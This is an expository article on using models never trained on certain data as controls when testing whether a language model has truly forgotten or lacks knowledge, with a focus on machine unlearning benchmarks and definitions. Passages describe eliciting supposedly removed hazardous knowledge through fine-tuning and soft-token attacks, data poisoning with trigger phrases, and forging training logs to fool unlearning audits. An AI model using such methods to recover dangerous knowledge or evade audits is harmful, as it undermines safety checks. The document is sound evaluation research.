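# Models that never saw the data, as a reference for testing whether a model lacks knowledge

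## Why a test for missing knowledge needs a model that never had it

A never-exposed model is an AI model whose training data did not contain particular material. Because it cannot have learned that material, researchers use it as a reference for judging whether another model lacks knowledge of it. Most of this work concerns large language models, which learn by predicting the next word or word fragment in very large collections of text. What a language model learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can look up a fact in the weights as they would in a database, so researchers have to test the model to find out whether it has learned something.

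A company may decide whether to release a model based on a test for dangerous knowledge. Suppose a team searches a model for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. The team asks the model several hundred expert questions, tries prompts designed to get around its refusals, examines its internal state, and finds nothing. Someone must then decide whether the knowledge is absent or the search failed, though the results would look the same either way. This decision matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, because the developer can't recall the copies if the search missed something.

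Developers can sometimes avoid having to show that a model lacks knowledge by making a weaker claim. Before releasing its open-weight model Inkling, Thinking Machines ran internal evaluations, had four outside organizations test the model, and did a fine-tuning study meant to bring out worst-case capabilities. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* concludes that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already pose. That conclusion compares Inkling with existing models, so it could hold for a model that knows a good deal of dangerous biology. Claiming that a model lacks the knowledge altogether requires different evidence.

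### The data and the models

Much of the vocabulary comes from machine unlearning, a field that tries to remove the influence of selected data from a model after training. The *original model* is the one trained on all the data. The *forget set* is the data whose influence someone wants to remove, and the *retain set* is the rest. An *unlearned model* is the original model after a procedure meant to remove that influence without full retraining. A *retrained model* is trained from scratch on the retain set alone, using the same training procedure as the original. Terms vary between papers. For example, *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses "base model" for the original model and "retain model" for the retrained one.

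Retraining a model without the data it should forget (the forget set) is expensive, so unlearning methods try to approximate the retrained model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes suppression, where a model stops producing answers it could still produce, from true forgetting, defined as equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. None of the unlearning methods reviewed in the paper meets that standard.

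A *filtered model* is also trained from scratch, but its makers choose what to exclude by topic instead of from a list of documents. Before pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, they filter the text with a word list, a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories), or both, and remove whatever is flagged. Anthropic used a classifier this way to remove potentially harmful information, partly because existing unlearning methods struggle to remove it after training without impairing other capabilities.

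With a retrained model, the experimenter knows exactly which documents are missing, but not whether the remaining documents teach the same thing. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, point out that a fact or capability may derive from records nobody has identified, so a convenient forget set can omit some of its sources. With a filtered model, the experimenter knows only which topic the filter targeted, because the filter will let through some documents on that topic and discard harmless ones that share their vocabulary. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered dual-use biology (knowledge with both medical and military applications) out of the text they trained language models on, and deliberately erred on the side of removing too much.

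Both kinds of filtering error make a filtered model a worse reference. If hazardous text leaked through, the reference has some of the knowledge it should lack, and a test calibrated on it will miss hazardous knowledge in other models. If the filter also removed a lot of ordinary biology, the test will count other models' knowledge of that biology as hazardous.

A model can also be never-exposed because it is older than the data. In some of their experiments, Feng and colleagues used Phi-1.5, a small language model that came out before the benchmark existed.

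### Looking for knowledge in a model

An *absence test* is any measurement that people use to argue that a model lacks some knowledge. Some absence tests examine the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a sentence. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from these activations, such as whether the sentence is true. If the probe does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations carry that information in some form, but the model may not use it. Part of the probe's score may also come from what the probe itself learned from its labeled training examples.

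Other absence tests rely on the model's answers. *Elicitation* means trying to make a model show knowledge that it does not show by default. A tester may rephrase the question, put a few solved examples in the prompt, or run an automated search for a string of characters that brings out the answer. *Fine-tuning* goes further by training the model a little more on a small set of chosen examples, which changes its weights. Feng and colleagues treat fine-tuning as an upper bound on what the other attacks can extract, since it gives the tester the most freedom.

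A few unlearning methods and benchmarks recur throughout the research. *Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training on the forget set, adjusting the weights so that the model predicts that text worse. *Negative preference optimization* (NPO) does much the same, but pushes less on a forget-set answer as it becomes less probable relative to the original model. *Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) steers the activations for forget-set text toward a fixed random direction while keeping those for retain-set text close to the original model's. The benchmark *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) has questions and answers about 200 invented authors, whom no model can have learned about before the benchmark appeared. *WMDP* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that serve as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge.

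### Two ways to be wrong, two controls

Feng and colleagues describe a case from earlier work by Łucki and colleagues in which plain questioning missed almost all the knowledge a model still had. The original model answered 64.4% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. After unlearning with RMU, it answered 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so a tester who stopped there would have reported the knowledge gone. Fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set brought the score back to 62.4%. Five examples can hardly contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge had presumably stayed in the weights. Rewording the questions can also reveal knowledge that a test missed, even without fine-tuning. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) found unlearned models that matched the retrained model on the phrasings used in unlearning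 but still showed knowledge of the facts when the questions were paraphrased.

A well-known neuroscience study illustrates the opposite error. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis indicated brain activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes checking for this error in AI by running the whole analysis on a system known to contain nothing relevant and seeing whether it still returns a finding. The paper demonstrates this on a copy of the language model BERT with random weights. A probe trained to tell positive from negative film reviews still did better than chance on this copy.

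A network with random weights has learned nothing, though, not even English. A test for one particular body of knowledge needs a comparison model that has the usual general training and lacks only that knowledge, because general training alone can raise a model's score well above chance. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. A model that had learned from ordinary quizzes that the longest answer is often correct could therefore beat guessing by 21 points without any knowledge of pathogens. Unlike a random network, a never-exposed model would reveal this problem.

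An absence test therefore needs two controls. A model that never saw the data shows how often the test reports knowledge the model lacks. Its score is the test's *false-positive floor*, and a score at or below the floor is no sign of retained knowledge. A model known to hold the knowledge, usually the original model, shows how often the test misses knowledge that is present. Xu and colleagues likewise treat a retrained model as the reference for removal and the original model as proof that there was something to remove. In image recognition, where networks are small enough to retrain routinely, researchers can run both controls. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that a probe recognized a withheld class of pictures 98.2% of the time in the original model and 45.1% in the retrained one, on a dataset with ten classes. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) also found that a probe could read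 the withheld class from a retrained model whose own outputs never named that class. For this reason, *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) measures leftover knowledge relative to the retrained model's score instead of chance.

The controls have to go through the same treatment as the model under test, especially when the test uses fine-tuning, which can teach a model new knowledge as well as reveal what it already has. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some of the TOFU authors, its accuracy also rose on questions about other authors it had never read about. They could easily have mistaken the same rise in an unlearned model for returning memory. Some tests fail this check entirely. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attack which optimizes the model's numerical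 input draws TOFU answers about as easily from models that never trained on TOFU.

### An example with invented numbers

In this invented example, a company has used an unlearning method to remove a model's knowledge of a restricted laboratory technique, and checks the result with a probe. Its staff write 1,000 statements about the technique, half of them true and half false. They train the probe on the model's activations for 800 of the statements and test it on the other 200. The probe classifies 80% of those correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

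On its own, the score suggests that the unlearning failed. Suppose the company then trains a new probe in the same way on a model retrained without any text about the technique, and this probe scores 52%. A model that never saw the text has almost none of the signal that lets the first probe tell true from false, so it is reasonable to conclude that the unlearned model still carries the information.

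Now suppose the probe on the retrained model scores 79%. Perhaps general chemistry is enough to rule out most of the false statements, or perhaps the staff worded them a little awkwardly and the probe learned to detect that. Either way, the unlearned model's 80% is no longer evidence that the unlearning failed. Whether it is evidence of success depends on the original model. If a probe scores 97% there, the test can detect the knowledge, and the drop to within a point of the retrained model's score is evidence that unlearning removed it. If a probe on the original model scores only 81%, the test can barely distinguish a model that knows the technique from one that never saw it, so the company can't use it to judge whether the unlearning worked.

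Chance affects these comparisons. With 200 statements, the standard error on a score of 80% is nearly three points, so a difference of one point means little. Retraining adds more variation. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two models retrained on the same data differ slightly. This variation, called *retraining noise*, is unlikely to explain a gap of 28 points. To find out whether it could explain a gap of five points, the company would have to retrain several copies and measure how much their scores vary.

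Even with both controls, a low score shows only that the model did poorly on that particular test. In the RMU case, the original model scored 64.4% on the plain WMDP questions, which made it a good positive control, but the questions still failed to detect knowledge that a little fine-tuning recovered. The original model can show that a test detects knowledge in the form that model holds it, but unlearning may change the form without removing the knowledge.

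### Instrument and product

Researchers who use a never-exposed model only to calibrate tests can keep it in the laboratory, and it need not be good at anything as long as its ignorance is certain and it otherwise resembles the model under test. Developers also release filtered models to the public, and their safety claim then rests on the model's ignorance. A companion post to EleutherAI's filtering study, *Deep Ignorance*, argues that even a fully jailbroken model, one whose refusals a user has defeated, is unlikely to help if it is entirely ignorant of the dangerous subject. The model card for OpenAI's *gpt oss* states that the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. For models trained on biological sequences instead of prose, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald,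 McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites ESM3-open, whose developers left out a large set of viral proteins, and Evo 2, whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) says developers have sometimes cited such filtering to justify publishing weights.

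O'Brien and colleagues propose filtering as a safeguard for open-weight releases and offer their filtered models as a test-bed for research on unlearning. They found that these models could still use dangerous information when a prompt supplied it. This is a serious gap in a released product, because a user can connect the model to a search engine. It does not make the models less useful as controls, because their weights still lack the information.

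There is also a risk of circular reasoning when the same filtered model is used to calibrate a probe and is released as a model that lacks hazardous knowledge. Calibrating the probe assumes that the model lacks this knowledge, while defending the release requires showing that it does. If the probe scores 79% on the filtered model, someone calibrating it will treat that score as the false-positive floor, but a critic of the release may take it as a sign that hazardous text slipped past the filter. The score alone is not enough to tell which of them is right. Invented material, such as TOFU's fictitious author profiles, avoids this dispute, although Chen and colleagues caution that nobody can guarantee its absence from models published after the benchmark.

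A released filtered model also needs the other control, a twin trained on the unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues trained one, but Evo 2 has none. Other researchers have improved some of Evo 2's dual-use capabilities by fine-tuning it on the excluded viral genomes. But as Maiwald and colleagues observe, nobody knows how well it would have performed without the filtering, so we can't tell how much of the loss the fine-tuning recovered.

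## Retraining as the definition of successful removal

Much of the literature on machine unlearning uses the retrained model to define success as well as to calibrate tests. Under this definition, an unlearning method has removed the forget set if nobody can distinguish the model it produces from one retrained without that data.

The definition grew out of requests to delete personal data. In 2015, Cao and Yang, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, observed that systems keep deriving new data from the data they collect, so a deleted record leaves traces elsewhere. They wanted systems to forget those traces too, both for privacy and for security. For example, if an attacker has planted false records in an anomaly detector's training data, the detector must forget them to be secure again. Cao later called this requirement completeness, meaning that removing a record must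 also reverse all its effects on the model. According to Lehigh University's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations*, Cao and Yang's method converts a learning system into a form that can be updated incrementally.

Ginart, Guan and colleagues pointed out in *Making AI Forget You* (2019) that, for many standard models, retraining from scratch is the only way to remove a person's data completely. For k-means clustering, which groups similar records, their two algorithms made deletion more than 100 times as efficient on average, with clusters of comparable quality. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019), Guo and colleagues relaxed the requirement by allowing the result to differ from retraining by a bounded amount. Their main method applies to linear models whose training loss has a single lowest point. It takes one calculated step toward the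 point that retraining would reach, and a random term added to the loss during training masks the small remaining error. The proof does not apply to language models, because their loss has no single lowest point.

### The definition step by step

*Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) sets out the definition formally. Let D be the full training data, F the forget set, and R the retain set, which is D without F. Because training involves chance, training on R gives a probability distribution over possible weights rather than a single model. Let V be a model drawn from that distribution, and U a model trained on D and then put through an unlearning procedure.

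*Exact unlearning* means that U and V have the same distribution for any D and F. The definition applies to a procedure over many runs, not to a single model. For example, a developer could retrain once on R, store the model, and return it every time someone asks for F to be removed. The model has never seen F, but the procedure fails the definition because retraining would give a different model each time. This doesn't matter to someone who only needs a model that never saw F. It matters more to someone who judges an unlearned model by its distance from a retrained one, because they need to know how much retrained models differ from each other. If the distance is no larger than that variation, the unlearned model may be as good as a retrained one.

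*Approximate unlearning* requires only that the two distributions be close. Researchers choose a distance measure and a tolerance τ (tau), and the procedure succeeds if the distance is at most τ. They can compare weights or behaviors, such as the answers to a fixed set of prompts. Yoon and colleagues accept many such choices as long as the comparison is with retraining. The choice still affects how informative a result is, because two models can agree on every prompt in a short list and disagree on most others.

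A common version borrows its measure from differential privacy, a framework that limits how much any one person's record can affect a published result. It has two parameters, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), and requires that for every set S of possible models:

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[V ∈ S] + δ

Pr[V ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U ∈ S] + δ

Here Pr[U ∈ S] is the probability that the unlearned model falls in S, and e is about 2.718. S could be all models that answer a certain question correctly. The factor e^ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small additional difference. Suppose ε is 0.1, so that e^ε is about 1.105, and δ is 0.01. If 20% of retrained models answer the question correctly, then between 17.2% and 23.1% of unlearned models must also do so. If ε and δ are both zero, the definition is again exact unlearning.

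Guo and colleagues' version of the definition, which *Hard to Forget* (2021) restates, covers the removal of one record and must hold for every dataset and every record in it. Only a proof about the procedure can establish this, because experiments can find violations but can't rule them out, however many trials succeed.

Even a rough experimental check needs many models. The guidelines for a 2023 unlearning competition called for more than 500. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, considered this too expensive for language models. Evaluations of language models therefore often compare one unlearned model with one retrained model, and need another source for their estimate of retraining noise.

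The definition also takes the training procedure as given, which is awkward for language models because they learn in stages. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets, changing only when the forget set came, and then ran identical unlearning on each model. The resulting change in accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems varied by more than 20 percentage points with the order, and models that had learned the forget set last were generally the slowest to forget it. For a simple linear model, they proved that gradient ascent drives two models trained in different orders apart exponentially, so both can't stay close to one retrained model. Giving each model its own retrained counterpart would not help for long, because the distance between the counterparts is fixed while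 the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing. The result doesn't cover methods that also train on retained data.

### How benchmarks apply the definition

TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, compares an unlearned model with one retrained model. Both start from the same pretrained model. The first is fine-tuned on all 200 authors and then unlearned, while the second is fine-tuned only on those in the retain set. Maini and colleagues need to repeat only the fine-tuning because the authors are invented, so the pretraining data contains nothing about them.

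The comparison uses a quantity called the *truth ratio*. One TOFU question asks which genre an author named Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The correct answer is historical fiction, and a wrong one is romance. For each question, Maini and colleagues take the probability that the model gives to a reworded correct answer and to five wrong answers in a similar form. They correct each probability for the length of the answer, then calculate:

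truth ratio = average probability of the wrong answers ÷ probability of the reworded correct answer

The correct answer is reworded because fine-tuning makes the exact training sentence unusually probable. If a model gives the reworded answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong answers 0.15 on average, the ratio of wrong to correct is 0.25, which suggests that the model knows the fact. If it gives both 0.3, the ratio is 1.

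*Forget quality* compares the truth ratios of the two models across the whole forget set, using a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For any value x, each model has some share of its ratios below x, and the test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares over all values of x. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues use the p-value as the score, so a high score means the test found no clear difference. The p-value was 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ for Llama-2-7B trained on all the authors compared with the same model trained without 10% of them.

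However, a high p-value is weak evidence of success, because it also depends on the number of questions. Suppose the largest difference is 20 percentage points. With 20 forgotten authors and 400 questions, the p-value is about 0.0000002, a clear failure. With two forgotten authors and 40 questions, the same difference gives a p-value of about 0.4, which would pass. Even on the small set, none of the four unlearning methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached 0.05. On larger sets some scored well, but only after the models had become unusable. Forget quality also changes considerably depending on whether the test uses the original or the reworded answers, according to *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025).

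Some recent papers, such as *TULIP* (2026), still calculate forget quality against a model trained only on the retain set, but others have dropped this reference. *KUDA* (2026) combines several measures into one score and treats a truth ratio near 1 as the goal, on the grounds that a model that has forgotten a fact can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A retrained model may not meet that goal, because it may favor historical fiction as a common genre, or favor one sentence because it reads more naturally than another. A model that never saw the data can also appear to have partial knowledge on other measures. Before training on the invented authors, Llama-2-7B scored 36% on a standard measure of how much wording its answers shared with the correct ones, compared with 98% after training. An unlearned model that scores zero on this measure therefore does not resemble a model that was never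 trained on the authors.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, found the same with real text. They used pretrained models that had seen neither BBC news articles from their dataset nor the Harry Potter books, and fine-tuned them on these texts. The model retrained without the forgotten articles still scored 33.1 on questions about them, against 63.9 for the original model. Gradient ascent and NPO brought the score to zero, which MUSE counts as a success because lower is better on that measure. Both methods also brought the score on retained articles to zero.

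MUSE's privacy measure does use the retrained model as its target. It asks whether an outsider could tell that the model once trained on the forget set. The outsider uses a membership inference attack, a method of guessing from a model's behavior whether a text was in its training data. MUSE runs this attack on forgotten texts and on similar texts the model never saw, and summarizes the result as an AUC. An AUC of 0.5 means the attack can't separate the two groups, and values near 0 or 1 mean it separates them almost perfectly. The score is then:

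PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) ÷ AUC of retrained model

A score near zero is good. On the news articles, the retrained model had an AUC of 0.47 and the original model scored about −100%. One version of gradient ascent scored 108%, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98. It had made the forgotten articles so improbable that they stood out from articles the model had never read, which revealed that they had been in the training data. A measure that only rewards poor recall would have missed this. *GROM* (2026) later reported a score of −3.8% on the same articles. A single score near zero may be partly luck, though, since *EvoMU* (2026) warns that the underlying attack's results can vary a lot with the texts chosen for the test.

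Averages can also hide individual records that a model has not forgotten. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) therefore test one record at a time and focus on vulnerable ones. Their framework, RULI, separates two questions that earlier tests had merged. In the privacy test, the tester tries to tell whether a record was unlearned or was never in the training data. In the efficacy test, the tester tries to tell whether a model's output on a record came from an unlearned model or a retrained one, which is close to a direct check of the definition. To learn what each kind of output looks like, the tester trains additional models with and without the record.

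The (ε, δ) definition limits how well any such test can do. With the values used above, a test that wrongly flags 1% of retrained outputs could correctly flag at most 2.1% of unlearned ones. RULI correctly flagged up to 54% of short text sequences unlearned with gradient ascent, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Naderloui and colleagues conclude that most approximate methods do not come close to retraining.

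Two other widely used benchmarks, RWKU and WMDP, have no retrained reference. RWKU tests whether a model can still be made to reveal facts about 200 famous people. WMDP supplies text to unlearn from, including biomedical papers, but nobody claims they are the only source of what a model knows. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) notes that WMDP requires the model to lack the knowledge after unlearning, whether or not it had it before. Since retraining is usually impractical, the survey restates the goal of unlearning for language models as no longer remembering the forget set while keeping everything else.

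### Reserving the word for retraining

Yoon and colleagues object to this broader use of "unlearning". They want to reserve the word for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set, and to judge success by comparison with retraining. They would use other names for training a model to refuse, lowering the probability of certain answers, and overwriting facts. They say these methods may be useful, but that a paper motivated by data deletion has not tested for deletion if it reports only that the model stopped answering.

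Their strongest reason is that a model can learn more from data than the data's content. They define a *derived capability* as a skill that plausibly comes from training on the forget set and extends beyond the examples in it. Suppose a company trains a model, without permission, on step-by-step mathematical solutions written by another company's model, and later has to remove them. The model could refuse every problem in that collection and still apply the reasoning skill it gained from the solutions to new problems.

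Only a comparison with a retrained model shows how much of the skill unlearning should remove. Suppose the original model solves 70% of new problems and a retrained model solves 50%. An unlearned model that still solves 70% has kept what it learned from the unauthorized solutions, even if it can't reproduce any of them. One that solves 30% has lost ability it would have gained from the permitted data. Yoon and colleagues accept that true unlearning may make a model worse at something its owner values.

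Data poisoning is a test case in which the derived capability is clearly unwanted. An attacker adds training examples that make the model misbehave, for instance whenever a certain phrase appears. Retraining without those examples would remove the behavior. Yoon and colleagues cite work by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove it, even though the forget set contained exactly the poisoned examples.

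They do not expect every researcher to retrain a frontier model. If retraining is impossible, they recommend naming the best available stand-in, such as a checkpoint saved before the forget set entered training, and saying what it fails to capture.

### When the goal is what a model can do

A developer worried about biological weapons instead wants a model that can't help with them, and doesn't particularly care which documents shaped it. Matching a retrained model isn't enough for this. If the developer removes 1,000 papers on a pathogen but textbooks in the retain set cover the same material, the retrained model will still know it, and so will a perfectly unlearned one. Yoon and colleagues agree, and say that such a model should answer. Choosing what to withhold so that the capability disappears is a separate problem.

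A match is also unnecessary. A model that does worse than a retrained one on questions about the pathogen doesn't meet the definition, but it may serve the developer's purpose better. Revealing that an unlearned model was once trained on a patient's record harms the patient, but revealing that it was once trained on virology papers helps an attacker very little. Matching could even be undesirable, because hazardous papers also teach ordinary biology that the developer wants the model to keep.

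When the goal is defined by capability, it is hard to decide where the capability ends. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who built the unlearning benchmark BLUR, give the example of a question about whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botox is made from botulinum toxin, which can also serve as a weapon, so it is unclear whether a model that has unlearned bioweapons should answer. The question could be settled by checking whether a retrained model answers, but that depends on which documents someone chose to leave out of its training data. Someone therefore still has to judge where the boundary lies, but does so earlier, when choosing the documents.

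The usual criterion for success on WMDP is a score no better than random guessing. As the RMU case showed, a model can come close to that score and still hold the knowledge, so a capability standard has to specify how hard the tester tried to elicit it. A tester who fine-tunes the model also needs a never-exposed model as a control. Yoon and colleagues' argument for defining successful removal by retraining is convincing for deletion requests and much less so for dangerous capabilities, but measuring removal requires a never-exposed reference model in both cases.

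### What the weights cannot prove

If a company says it has retrained its model without a certain record, an auditor can't verify the claim from the final weights alone. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training with the record and training without it can lead to the same weights, up to a tiny numerical error.

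Each training step calculates how the weights should change for each example in a batch, then applies the average. In large batches individual differences tend to cancel out, so two different batches can produce almost the same step. For each batch that contained the record, the company can look for one without it that has nearly the same effect. It can then present a training log that omits the record and still leads to the model it already had. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. They tried it on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, sampling many batches without a given image and keeping the one whose step came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was about one millionth.

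They conclude that a definition based on closeness to retrained weights is meaningless, since a company could meet it without changing anything. This objection is too strong when applied to the distributional definition, which concerns what ordinary random sampling from the retain set would produce, whereas a forger picks batches to reproduce a known result. But an auditor who has only the finished weights sees a single outcome and can't tell which procedure produced it.

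Later work suggests that forged logs are easier to catch. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves for several classes of model that the examples able to closely imitate a given training step are extremely rare. A forger would have to use unusual data, which statistical tests could detect. The paper also cites experiments by Suliman and colleagues in which forged batches typically caused larger errors than the normal randomness of training. Detection depends heavily on how small an error the auditor can insist on, since rounding differences between computers already rule out an exact match. These checks also require the training log, so someone who has only a downloaded model's weights can't use them.

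Two models with identical weights have identical abilities, whatever their history, so a tester can check a model for dangerous abilities without knowing how it was trained. Using a model as a never-exposed reference does require knowing its training history. Thudi and colleagues recommend auditing the training process, and *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes doing this with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets a company prove it carried out a computation correctly without disclosing the data. Without such a proof, anyone who relies on the reference has to trust the developer's records of what went into training.

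## Small experiments with an exact counterpart model

Evaluators of commercial models rarely have a retrained model for comparison, but researchers working with small models can build one. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung invented facts, taught them to language models, and then repeated the same training without some of those facts. They did this 45 times, gave the retrained models the same tests as the unlearned ones, and found that some of the tests were faulty.

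### Eight invented facts

Yang and Yeung started from nine open models with about 0.4 to 1.7 billion parameters, drawn from five families (Qwen2.5, SmolLM2, Pythia, GPT-2 and OLMo-2). They invented facts, each linking a made-up subject to a made-up object, and used four as the forget set and four as facts to retain. To make the original model, they continued a starting model's pretraining for 200 to 250 steps on text that stated the facts in three phrasings, mixed with Wikipedia passages. To make the retrained model, they went back to the same starting model and replayed the same sequence of text without the forget facts. Five random seeds for each of the nine starting models gave 45 pairs of original and retrained models, which they call cells.

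Replaying the sequence keeps the remaining text in the same order, which matters because Yu and colleagues found that training order alone can change how a model unlearns. Any difference between the two models in a matched pair comes from either the forget facts or chance in training, so the experiment can support causal claims that a comparison between two unrelated models can't.

The four retained facts rule out the trivial solution of returning to the starting model, which would otherwise be perfect unlearning. Going back loses the retained facts too, and raises the model's loss on them to 6.6 nats, compared with 2.4 for the retrained model. Loss here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, measured in *nats*. A probability of 50% is a loss of 0.69 nats, and 1% is a loss of 4.6. Each additional nat divides the probability by about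 2.7.

Yang and Yeung made 16 or 20 unlearned models, or candidates, from each original model, 820 in total. They tried four settings each of gradient ascent, NPO and two or three methods meant to return the model to its earlier state. *KL reversion* trains the model to answer questions about the forget facts as the starting model would. *Task-vector negation* measures how the weights change when the starting model learns only the forget facts, then subtracts that change. The third method masks out selected weights and works only on models with a suitable architecture.

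An invented fact is about the simplest thing a model can know. Nothing else in the training text implies it, so leaving out a small set of sentences removes it. A skill such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure draws on many documents that also teach other things, and this experiment gives little evidence of how unlearning would affect such a skill.

### The same facts in new words

Researchers often judge an unlearned model by comparing its answers with the retrained model's on the phrasings used in training. Yang and Yeung measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ more. KL reversion and task-vector negation ended about 2 to 4 nats from the retrained model. Gradient ascent and NPO remained about 5 to 7 nats away, even after a search over 32 configurations.

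On phrasings that had played no part in training or unlearning, however, the loss on the forget facts for candidates that passed the usual comparison averaged 2.82 nats below the level for facts a model never learned (confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16). That gap corresponds to about 17 times the probability, so these models still knew the facts.

Methods that train on particular sentences generalized worst to new phrasings, where between 77% and 87% of the candidates from KL reversion, gradient ascent and NPO still showed knowledge of the forget facts. Methods that edit the weights directly generalized better but damaged the model's knowledge of the facts it was meant to retain. KL reversion had looked like one of the two best methods on the familiar phrasings, but none of its candidates met the stricter standard that Yang and Yeung eventually adopted.

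The order of training can also affect whether forgetting carries over to another wording. Yu and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-3B two differently worded answers and a refusal for each of 40 unsafe prompts, in six orders. They then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the two wordings. The other wording also became improbable in only two of the six orders.

Larger models show a similar weakness. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) replaced names in multiple-choice questions with descriptions, so that a model has to work out who or what the question is about. After unlearning, Qwen3-8B still correctly answered 58% to 69% of the questions it had answered correctly before. In about nine cases out of ten, it reconstructed the supposedly forgotten name in its written reasoning, which is good evidence that it retained the knowledge. The accuracy is harder to interpret, because the study had no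 model that had never seen the data to show how many questions can be answered by elimination.

### How far two retrainings differ

Yang and Yeung also measured retraining noise. They trained their models in a low-precision number format, in which small rounding differences can change the result from run to run. In one cell from each family, they rebuilt the retrained model three times and compared the rebuilt models fact by fact, using new phrasings. In the median family, the 90th percentile of the difference was 0.93 nats, or a factor of about 2.5 in probability. Across families, this percentile ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats, and Qwen was the noisiest.

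The gap of 2.82 nats is therefore about three times the typical retraining noise. Because it is an average over 948 measurements of individual facts, chance would affect it much less than it would affect any single measurement. For a single fact in a Qwen model, however, a gap of that size could be due to chance variation in training.

Retraining noise looks far smaller when researchers average loss over ordinary text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 0.008 between runs in the loss of a 300-million-parameter model. If the variation is roughly normal, nine out of ten pairs of runs would differ by less than about 0.02, which is nearly 50 times smaller than the 0.93 nats found for single facts. An evaluator who estimated noise from average loss would therefore mistake many chance differences for retained knowledge.

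The contrast fits the findings of *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025), which compared models trained from scratch with different seeds. The models agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the", but much less on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they disagreed more at the end of training than at the start. Absence tests usually involve rare names and technical terms, where this disagreement is greatest.

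Noise measured in small models may not apply to large ones. Fehlauer and colleagues compared models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. The larger ones became more alike again late in training, while the smallest ended about as different as they began, so large models might be less noisy. However, Yang and Yeung's retrained models share all of their original pretraining and differ only in the last few hundred steps, so their figures exclude any noise from the earlier stage. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to an existing set of five and found broadly consistent behavior, with a few outlier runs that went unusually badly or well. Three rebuilt models are too few to show how common such outliers are.

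The original model is also a product of chance, and this can matter more. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained 75 image classifiers for each dataset and unlearned from each of them ten times. They split the variance of the average result into two parts:

variance of the average = (training variance + unlearning variance ÷ J) ÷ I

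Here, I is the number of original models and J is the number of unlearning runs from each. For one method, UNSIR, the training variance in accuracy on the forgotten class was about 38.6 squared percentage points and the unlearning variance about 22.9. Ten unlearning runs from one original model would leave a standard error of 6.4 points, and more runs from that model could not bring it below 6.2. One run from each of ten original models would reduce it to 2.5.

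In a smaller test on TOFU with a one-billion-parameter language model, Lanyon and colleagues found that gradient ascent's scores spanned nearly the full possible range across five training seeds. In their image experiments, the retrained models generally varied less than the unlearned ones, so a single retrained model may be a tolerable reference even where a single unlearned model provides little evidence about the method. Yang and Yeung used five seeds per model, which covers some of this variation, but they measured retraining noise in only one cell per family.

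### Comparing forgotten facts with facts nobody taught

Yang and Yeung also developed a test that doesn't need a retrained model. They wrote 16 more invented facts of the same kind and never taught them to any model. For each forgotten or never-taught fact, they measured the unlearned model's loss in new phrasings and subtracted the starting model's loss:

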